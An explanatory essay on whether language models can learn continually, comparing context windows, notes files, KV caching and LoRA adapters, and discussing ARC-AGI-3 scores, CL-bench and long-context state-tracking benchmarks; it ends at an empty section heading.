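# Continual learning and memory consolidation in AI: is in-context memory enough?

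## Where does a language model keep what it knows?

Continual learning is a machine-learning system's ability to keep improving from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. Memory consolidation, a term from neuroscience, is the process that turns recent, temporary memories into lasting, general knowledge. People do both without trying. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns a great deal before release and can pick up much more within a conversation, but its makers normally don't change the model while people use it. What it learns in a conversation therefore lasts only if something outside the model stores it. Some researchers expect longer inputs and better notes to make up for this limit, while others think that learning on the job requires changing the model itself.

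### Weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building an answer one token at a time. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine how the function behaves. Leading models have more than a trillion weights and learned from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of training experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines.

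Training sets the weights by small corrections. The model predicts the next token of existing text, then an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Anthropic's lesson for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. Anthropic calls this store of facts parametric memory.

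### The context window

The other store is the context window, which is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists its size as one million tokens for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window fills faster than one might expect because, besides the user's messages, it has to hold the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every file and search result the model opens, and the model's own reasoning and answers. Accuracy and recall fall as tokens accumulate, an effect known as context rot.

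Inside the model, attention is the mechanism by which one token draws on others. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query *q* with the key *kᵢ* of each token so far, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values *vᵢ* in those proportions:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

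Here *d* is the length of a key. The model repeats this step in many layers. In each layer, the step is followed by a feedforward block (also called an MLP) that applies the same fixed weights to every token separately.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. Providers also save them between requests. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, the cache holds keys and values but no text, and a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens. From the first changed token onward, the saved numbers are useless because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. With the cache, ten requests that share a long opening cost 2.15 times the price of processing that opening once, compared with ten times without the cache.

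The cache avoids reprocessing text that the user's software has kept and sent again. It adds nothing to the model's knowledge, and the text takes up as much of the context window as before. The cache is also temporary. On OpenAI's recent models, an entry is guaranteed to last 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher fee.

Material in the window can nevertheless change what a model is able to do. Show it five invoices labelled in an invented code, and it will probably label the sixth correctly. This is in-context learning: a change in ability that comes from material in the context, with no change to the weights. It extends to patterns that the model never met in training, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out. Their analysis shows how close the effect comes to a change of weights. In the simplest version, let *a* be the output of attention for some token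 when the context is absent, *a\** the output when it is present, and *W* the first weight matrix of the feedforward block. Then

W a\* = (W + ΔW) a, with ΔW = W(a\* − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Reading the context has the same effect on that token as leaving the context out and adjusting the weights by ΔW. This equality is exact, but it holds for useless contexts as well as helpful ones, so it doesn't by itself explain why the implied adjustments tend to be good. ΔW is also only a mathematical construct. It differs from token to token, and the model doesn't store it or keep its effect once the context is removed.

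### One rule, four places to put it

Suppose that an agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as opening files and posting entries, keeps the books of an importing firm. The firm has an odd rule: a freight bill belongs to the month in which the goods came off the ship, whatever date the invoice bears. On Monday the agent posts a bill by its invoice date, an accountant corrects it, and the agent gets the next thirty right. In the evening the session ends. (A session is one continuous run on a conversation or task; when it is over, the harness, which is the software around the model, clears the context.)

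If the rule was only in the context, it is lost by Tuesday. The new session starts from the same weights, so the agent will make Monday's mistake again. A cached copy of Monday's keys and values may still be on a server, but it is useful only if the harness sends Monday's text again, in which case the rule was preserved in the saved text. If the session had stayed open overnight, the rule would still be there on Tuesday morning, until the window filled and the harness replaced the older part with a summary (compaction), which might or might not mention freight.

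Suppose that on Monday the agent wrote "Freight: book by unloading date" in a notes file. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the first message. The freight rule survives word for word, and the accountant can read, correct or delete it. But whatever the agent left out of the note is lost, such as the awkward bill for a ship that took two days to unload across the end of a month. The note also has no effect until the harness loads it or a search retrieves it, and it takes up room in every session that uses it. The model's weights haven't changed, so each morning the agent has to learn the rule again from that one line.

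The third option requires someone to run some training on Monday night. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, the main weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small extra set, the adapter. Take a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices,

W′ = W + BA

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is very small. With *d* and *k* both at 12,288, *W* holds about 151 million numbers; with *r* at 4, *B* and *A* together hold about 98,000. *B* starts out as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training moves it. For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues got by with an adapter of 35 megabytes beside a model of 350 gigabytes.

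For the importer, the training examples could be Monday's invoices with their correct postings. On Tuesday the server loads the adapter, and the agent books freight by unloading date with no note in its context. The agent has kept a tendency, so it may follow the rule without being able to quote it, and it may make mistakes on cases unlike the examples. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. One server can hold many adapters at once, so every client firm could have its own. A single rule would also fit easily within an adapter's capacity. In its experiments, Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as training all the weights on small and medium datasets, and fell behind only when there was more data than the adapter could hold.

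Finally, the same training could change the main weights. The tendency would then appear in every session that runs on them, including those of other firms, for which the rule is wrong. The provider could avoid that by keeping a separate model for each customer, but this would take much more storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, against 354 gigabytes for one copy and a hundred adapters. To undo the change, the provider would have to go back to a saved copy. Companies have another reason to freeze the weights of a model in service. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on all the feedback it got.

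### What counts as continual learning

We can define a continual learner as a system in which something changes during use and stays changed. It is an effective continual learner to the extent that these changes happen all the time, produce useful knowledge and abilities from little experience, and leave existing abilities intact.

The definition doesn't specify where the change takes place, so an agent with a notes file meets the first part. A session that ran for months would come close, since a lesson need only last as long as it is useful. Some of today's systems therefore do learn continually, a little, and the real disagreement is about the second part. The notes file does well there in that it needed only one correction and damages nothing, but it does less well if the firm has four hundred such rules that affect one another.

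A system can also lose knowledge or abilities in two ways. When the harness clears the context on Monday evening, the system returns to an earlier state, without the freight rule but otherwise unchanged. Careless training on freight bills, by contrast, might make the agent worse at payroll by altering weights that its payroll ability depended on. This is called overwriting, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Starting a new session cannot cause overwriting because it doesn't change the weights.

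The kind of thing the agent has to learn also matters. That this importer dates freight by unloading is a fact. Finding the unloading date quickly in a badly scanned bill from an unfamiliar carrier is a skill. Psychologists make much the same distinction between declarative memory, which a person can recollect, and non-declarative memory, which shows only in performance. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* classes an interpreter's ability to translate speech in real time as non-declarative, so a skill need not be physical. A concept is a reusable idea that changes how one understands new cases. The accountant's odd rule rests on the concept that a cost belongs to the period in which the firm gets the goods. An agent that had grasped this could work out how to treat customs duty and marine insurance, even if nobody had corrected it on either. One line in a file is plainly enough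 for the fact. It is probably too little for the skill, and it is much less clear whether a written note can convey a concept.

### The comparison with amnesia

Writers on the subject often compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that what a model knows is either in its present context or in weights set during training, and that nothing in the context ever reaches the feedforward weights. They also describe a standard model as having only two update rates: infinite for attention, which adapts to every token, and zero for the feedforward blocks, which never change in use.

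The best-known patient was Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who had surgery on both medial temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Afterward he could hold information for about 30 seconds but could no longer turn it into long-term memory, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* The comparison is fair in that a language model also lacks a path from its context to its weights. But it misleads about the consequences, first because a model can hold much more in its context. A model's window fits three copies of *Moby-Dick*, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about forty hours to read.

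Notes widen the difference between a model and a person with amnesia. Anthropic and Transformer both bring up *Memento*, the film whose hero cannot form memories and leaves himself clues. He has to find and read them one by one, and he forgets the first by the time he reaches the last. A model can take in a long file word for word in seconds, before it writes anything, and a thousand sessions can read the same file at once. This weakens an argument in one essay. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* infers the economic value of lasting memory from the fact that people with dense amnesia are not very employable in knowledge work. The inference is sound for an agent with no notes, but the patients are a poor guide to an agent with good ones, since none of them could reread like that. The cause of the condition also differs, since Molaison's loss was permanent, whereas a company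 can resume training whenever it likes.

In one respect, though, a frozen model is worse off than Molaison was. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. A model with fixed weights and no notes starts its thousandth day of freight bills exactly as it started its first. Milner's result is usually taken to show that the brain stores skills separately from knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) dispute this in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They argue that practice improved only the precision of Molaison's movements, since he had to hear the instructions again every day. A notes file can supply such instructions, but it is harder to say whether bookkeeping or programming involves something like that precision, which comes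 only with practice.

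## Does a test that fits in one session measure long-term learning?

Suppose the importing firm tests its bookkeeping agent at five o'clock on Monday, before the harness clears the context. After one correction earlier that day, the agent dates every freight bill in the test correctly. On Tuesday morning it has lost the rule, and the firm could not have predicted this from Monday's result.

There is nothing wrong with the exam. It shows that the agent can pick up a rule from one correction and apply it to bills it hasn't seen. But it can't separate an agent that will still know the rule next week from one that won't, because both give the same answers on Monday. The same problem affects any test that starts and ends within one session. The argument goes like this:

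1. A player learns and uses everything the test requires within one session.
2. The concepts it has to learn fit in the context window.
3. A model can use what is in its context window without any change to its weights.
4. A model with in-context memory alone can therefore get full marks.
5. Full marks therefore don't show that a model can transfer what it learned to long-term memory.

"Long-term memory" here covers any store that outlasts the session, whether that is the weights, an adapter or a notes file.

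Bayes' rule makes the last step exact. Write *L* for the hypothesis that the system can make the transfer, and *F* for full marks. Then

P(L | F) / P(not L | F) = [P(L) / P(not L)] × [P(F | L) / P(F | not L)]

If systems that can't make the transfer are as likely to get full marks as systems that can, the last fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds. Someone who gave the agent a one-in-five chance of remembering the freight rule on Tuesday should still give it one in five after seeing Monday's marks.

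A score from a single session doesn't lower the odds that the system can learn long-term either. The agent may have saved a note, or the firm may train an adapter overnight. Finding out requires looking at how the system works or testing it again after clearing the context, as some newer tests do.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games meant to measure how well a player learns something entirely new. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers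 and conventions such as green for "go" so that knowledge of the world would help little.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine concepts from earlier ones. In ar25, for example, level 1 depends on mirrored movement, and level 2 adds a mirror axis the player can shift. The designers wanted people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes. In their trials, successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

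They also made the games unlike each other. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient, because if each solver had 100 lines and the two had 40 in common, the combined program would have 160 lines, only 20% shorter, and both games would pass. Still, even a player who remembered the last ten games perfectly would probably gain little on the eleventh beyond general habits, such as treating the first level as a tutorial. The human testers could form such habits, since they played about nine games in a 90-minute sitting.

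So the first premise holds by design, because a player learns everything it needs to know about a game while playing it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless uses the term "continual learning" for carrying lessons from one level to the next. The term makes more sense for human players, since even eight minutes of play calls on what psychologists consider long-term memory. Henry Molaison, who retained new information for only about half a minute, would probably have forgotten the point of level 1 by halfway through level 2. A model can keep the lesson in its context the whole time, so the same game may not test its long-term memory.

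The score is based on how few actions a player needs. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the AI used. Then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Ten people try each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who complete it. It used to be the second-best player, but luck then counted for too much, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

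Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 21. A model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or about 14%, for that game. The total score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think and write notes at any length without losing points. It gains no points for remembering the game afterward.

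### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. The later scores for the November models and for Gemini in the Standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

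| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns on the right differ only in what the harness, the software around the model, keeps during a game. Neither harness changes the model's weights. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies in context, where the model can leave notes for itself, but discards its hidden reasoning, the text it produces before replying, after every move. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction when the history gets long.

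OpenAI had found out in July how much this matters. It couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. When its researchers looked at the model's attempts, they saw that it had to work out each game again at every move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

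The researchers changed both settings, keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. (People score well below 100% because many don't finish and extra moves lower the score sharply.) OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score. It also gives no separate figures for the two settings, so we can't tell which change helped more.

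ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar effect at every setting for how much the model reasons before it replies. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so keeping track of its session helped more than extra reasoning did. A model with reasoning turned off should have little hidden reasoning to keep, so compaction probably accounts for most of the gain at that setting.

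Oddly, in the Standard results, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

ARC Prize chose the barer setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of whoever wrote the software. Before launch, it had seen how misleading a specialised harness could be. With one built at Duke University around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains nothing specific to these games, so that objection doesn't apply to it. It gives a model the same kind of memory within a session that ordinary users get in ChatGPT.

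The adapter scores are decisive for the argument about session length. GPT-6.2 Astra has confirmed the prediction that a system with in-context memory alone can get full marks. The consultancy Forrester summarized the result well when it wrote "Self-learning is here for one session" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Some of the learning may even have happened before the session. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that leading models' training data included the benchmark's two predecessors. Gemini 3, for instance, correctly used the code that links numbers to colours in those puzzles, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If AI companies have since trained their models on many similar games, the models' weights would already contain many of the right concepts before play began. The models would then have less to learn during play, and their scores would be even weaker evidence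 of lasting learning from use.

### The rules fit, but the record doesn't

Even if the concepts fit in the context window, a record of the game doesn't. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. OpenAI's software turns each cell into about one token, so a frame takes up roughly 4,100 tokens. A window of 175,000 tokens holds 42 frames, or about 40 after leaving room for the model's own words.

That isn't enough to hold level 6 of the game vc33, which alone takes about 50 actions, and a single action can produce several frames if something moves across the screen. A model that kept only the latest frames would lose the start of level 6 before it reached the end, along with everything from levels 1 to 5. It would also lose any notes from that time unless it had copied them into a newer reply. Even a window of one million tokens would hold only 244 frames, and a game of 300 actions would produce at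 least 300.

The rules of the game, by contrast, take up almost no space. If a full description of how the controls work, the goal and the current state took 300 tokens, it would be less than a tenth the size of one frame and fill about 0.2% of the window. A model therefore has to condense a long record into a short description, and in the Standard harness it must do this in its own visible notes.

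GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a notation it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured pieces, the line "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" records where to click for each operation. Another line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like these, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so what it kept was enough to play well.

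Earlier models had trouble with this step. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 0.5%, and found that a model could win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. On level 2, where the player has to match shapes and push things, it kept a version of the same theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often came up with the right idea among several others but didn't commit to it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

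Neither failure involved long-term memory. Opus 4.7 remembered its theory, but the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5's indecision may be partly due to a harness that discarded its reasoning after each move, though this is hard to establish from the replays. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no better evidence about long-term learning than a high one.

### Are good notes a kind of memory?

One reply is that the argument's idea of memory is too narrow. If the record of a game is too long to keep, a player who wins must have decided what mattered and stored it in a usable form, which is a large part of what we mean by remembering. ARC Prize lists memory among the abilities its interactive games test, meaning how a player chooses to store experience for later use.

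The reply is right about one thing: selecting and generalising are part of consolidation, and Astra did both.

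## How well do models learn new concepts inside the context window?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights. It could do so because training gives a model general procedures for using new text, as well as facts. Researchers have reverse-engineered two of these procedures in small models.

### How fixed weights can learn

One procedure is copying. Suppose the importing firm's ledger gives a carrier called Halvorsen the code K7, and Halvorsen appears again forty invoices later. In one layer, attention lets each token take on information about the token just before it, so "K7" now includes information about "Halvorsen". In a later layer, the new "Halvorsen" produces a query that matches this information. Attention then copies the value from "K7", making "K7" the most likely next token. Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021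 and named it the induction head. It works for names and codes that never occurred in training because the weights hold only the procedure of finding an earlier occurrence and repeating what followed it.

Copying can't produce an answer that isn't already in the context. For that, the model has to generalise from examples, and von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do it. Gradient descent is the method of small corrections that sets a model's weights in training. They took a very simple learning problem, which is to find a matrix *W* such that *y* = *Wx*, given *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*). If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size *η* changes it by

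ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a new input *x* becomes

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) yᵢ

This sum weights each known answer *yᵢ* by how well its input matches the new one. Attention computes the same kind of sum if the new input serves as the query, the old inputs as keys and the old answers as values. The only difference is that ordinary attention first turns the match scores into proportions.

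With two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent moves *W* from 0 to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. This is the right rule, so an input of 3 gives 6. For the same input, the attention sum is 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which also gives 6 without changing any weights.

This proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only models on an endless supply of random problems of this type. A trained single layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside its training range. Apart from a scaling factor, its weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Five-layer models predicted better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, the first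 layer learned to copy each answer to its input and the second layer did the gradient step, so generalising depended on copying.

All this happened in small models that only did regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained models instead use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. It is a hypothesis that a model the size of Astra does gradient descent in the context. The equation from Dherin and colleagues doesn't show whether this is true, since it would hold whatever procedure the model used.

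### A language from one grammar book

A better test of concept learning is to give a model knowledge that can't have been in its training data. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues did this with Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua. They put material from a grammar book into the context and asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. The best models of the time made real progress but did worse than a person who had learned from the same material.

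A grammar book contains example sentences, such as "bal se sorat koraru" ("The dog has bitten the fish"), and explanations, such as that the ending *-at* marks *sor*, "fish", as the object. A follow-up by Aycock and colleagues, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), compared prompts containing only the book's example sentences with prompts containing only the rest of its text. Almost all of the book's benefit came from the example sentences.

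The experiment shows that the models of 2024 got little out of grammatical explanations when translating. They may still have done more than match words, because the examples contain grammar too. The ending *-at* also appears in a sentence about someone sending "me" money, where *an* is "me" and *anat* is "me" as an object. Anyone who compares the two sentences can guess what the ending does and put it on a new noun. The experiment doesn't show how much grammar the models worked out this way.

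### Applying an unfamiliar rulebook

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers much more than language. Experts wrote its 500 contexts, which took about 20 hours each. The contexts are full of knowledge that models were unlikely to have because it was invented, altered, very new or obscure. One sets out the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so nearly every success is due to learning from the context.

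The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. These scores make the models look worse than they were, because a task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average and missing one fails the whole task. If GPT-5.1 had met each criterion independently with the same probability, that probability would have been about 92%. The criteria aren't independent, but a model could still get most of a task right and score nothing. The CL-bench scores are also probably out of date, since the models are from 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose fast in 2026. The differences between kinds of task are more informative than the overall scores.

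GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved finding and applying provisions in laws and regulations. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and reason from principles. In the hardest category, they had to discover laws in data or reason inside a simulated environment, and they solved only 11.8% of the tasks on average. This seems to contradict the Kalamang result, in which examples helped more than stated rules. This may be because a new Kalamang sentence shares words and endings with the examples in the book, so a model can translate much of it by combining pieces of them, whereas a physical law doesn't resemble any of the individual measurements in a table.

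Most failures came from poor use of the information in the context. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context and 62% involved misapplying it, with many involving both. In one task, an operator of delivery drones asked for an urgent shipment of hazardous goods and named a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified that the manual contained no such function and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required, and the model never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

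*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods of retrieving, reorganising, reflecting on or checking the context, and they gained little over putting all of it in the prompt. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, so they fit easily. The paper also traced about 17,500 requirements for a good answer to their sources. It found 95.5% of them in the task or its context, and 71.6% were stated outright.

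### Learning a pattern without being able to use it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models to find out how a model can fail to use information in its context. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid and showed each model a long random walk across it, in which every word was a neighbour of the one before. The text never mentioned a grid. As the walk went on, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words became more alike, until the distances between these representations roughly matched the grid's layout.

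The models had learned the layout, in a sense. Lepori and colleagues then added a few pairs of words in which the second word was two squares below the first, and asked for the missing half of a new pair. The open models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the walk, some of them got more than 75% right. The researchers call the models' representation of the layout inert, because the models could learn the rule from examples but often couldn't apply it to a layout they had learned only from the walk.

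GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in text before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. With the coordinates written out, the two Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

Newer models have replaced these, but the result fits what happened on ARC-AGI-3, where models did far better once the harness let them keep their own reasoning. When a model writes "two squares down" in its reasoning, the phrase becomes part of the context, and every later step can use it. A pattern that exists only in the model's activations may help the model do little more than continue the same sequence. If so, much of what we call learning a concept in context is putting it into words, and the model can also save those words in a notes file.

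### Does a lesson survive the next one?

An agent that learns the freight rule in the morning may spend the rest of the day on payroll before it needs the rule again. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models retain what they learned in context after seeing other material. It uses random Markov chains, which are as meaningless as the nonsense syllables in early memory research. In each chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. A model sees a stretch of one chain, then stretches of others, and then must predict the first chain again. A score of 1 means that its predictions match the table exactly, and 0 means that they are no better than treating all symbols as equally likely.

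When five practice blocks on an eight-symbol chain were spread out among other chains, the open model Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 straight after practice and 0.79 after 600 steps of a different chain. A small network that learned from the same stream by ordinary gradient descent fell from 0.58 to 0.45. Spreading out the practice worked better than doing it all at once, as it does for people, and the best gap between blocks was 100 to 400 steps.

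The paper's title overstates these results. The experiment lasted only a few thousand steps, and the lesson stayed in the context, so Llama could consult it throughout, while the small network had to rely on its weights. The researchers also did not compare Llama with a version of itself that had learned by updating its weights. The phrase "like humans" is based partly on a measure of how far a model's forgetting curve is from human ones. By the paper's formula, a typical person would score about 3, and the closest model scored 273.

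In an ordinary transformer like Llama, new tokens don't alter the keys and values of old ones, so a second lesson can't overwrite the first. The experiment confirms this, but the model can still fail to pick out the right tokens as the context grows.

### Longer contexts and longer chains

Models can accept a long input without using it well, as Mai and Attia (2025) pointed out in *HELM Long Context*. For a long time, the standard test was to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. The leading models of mid-2026 scored almost perfectly on such tests, even at 512,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 30 models on two harder skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

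One skill is state tracking, or working out the current state after a long series of changes, such as where a ball is after someone has swapped the cups many times. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better on such puzzles than a naive guessing strategy. The other skill is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move in a new position after reading a long record of that player's games. Scores sometimes improved at moderate lengths but declined at the longest ones, even though more games should make the prediction easier.

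The decline in pattern learning is evidence against the hope that an agent will get steadily better as experience accumulates in its context. But the test conditions were strict. The models had at most about 16,000 tokens to reason about inputs up to 32 times as long, and some ran out before they finished. They were also instructed not to solve the state-tracking puzzles with code, whereas the bookkeeping agent could use a ten-line script to follow a thousand stock movements.

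The difficulty depends on how facts are linked as well as on length. Ai2's *StateBench*, introduced in November 2026, tests four kinds of change separately. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), reports how several Gemini, Claude and GPT models did on each.

| Kind of change | In code | In the firm's books | Leading models |
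|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | a supplier's tax number | do well |
| Replaced | x = 4, later x = 2 | a carrier's phone number | do well |
| Built on its own old value | x = x + 5 | an account balance | get much worse as the sequence grows |
| Taken from another item | x = y | two containers trading places | get much worse, and score near zero on the hardest problems |

A model needs only the latest entry to find a carrier's phone number, but it needs every entry to work out an account balance. If it handled each entry correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get the phone number right 99.9% of the time, however often the number had changed. It would get the balance right only 37% of the time after 1,000 entries and less than 1% of the time after 5,000.

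A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no standard transformer can follow arbitrarily long series of swaps within those steps. Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit, but longer series take more tokens.

Models can also confuse one chain of facts with another. *When Context Changes* (2026) examined failures on a test in which the model has to follow several chains of linked variables. In 99.5% of the failures, the answer included a value from the wrong chain. On average, the answers contained only 37% of the variables they should have. An agent working for a firm with four hundred interacting rules would face a similar task. It might be able to quote any of the rules and still get a bill wrong when it involves six of them.

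### What a long context costs

Everything a model learns in context has to stay in the KV cache, the store of keys and values, for as long as the model is using it. The size of the cache is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and the head size is the length of one key or value.

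Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally uses two bytes per number. Its key-value cache therefore takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up 13.1 gigabytes, slightly less than the model's weights, which need about 16. The model's window ends at about 128,000 tokens, but a hypothetical model of the same shape would need 131 gigabytes for a million tokens, about eight times as much as its weights. The text of those million tokens would fit in about four megabytes.

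All users of a server can share one copy of the weights, but each session needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with other sessions. With ordinary attention, the hardware must also read the whole cache for every new token. Designers can shrink the cache by using fewer key-value heads or fewer bytes per number, and some newer architectures replace it with a fixed-size memory. For Llama, though, 267 tokens of context take up as much space as the 35-megabyte adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3, a model more than twenty times Llama's size.

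## Could a long enough context replace learning in the weights?

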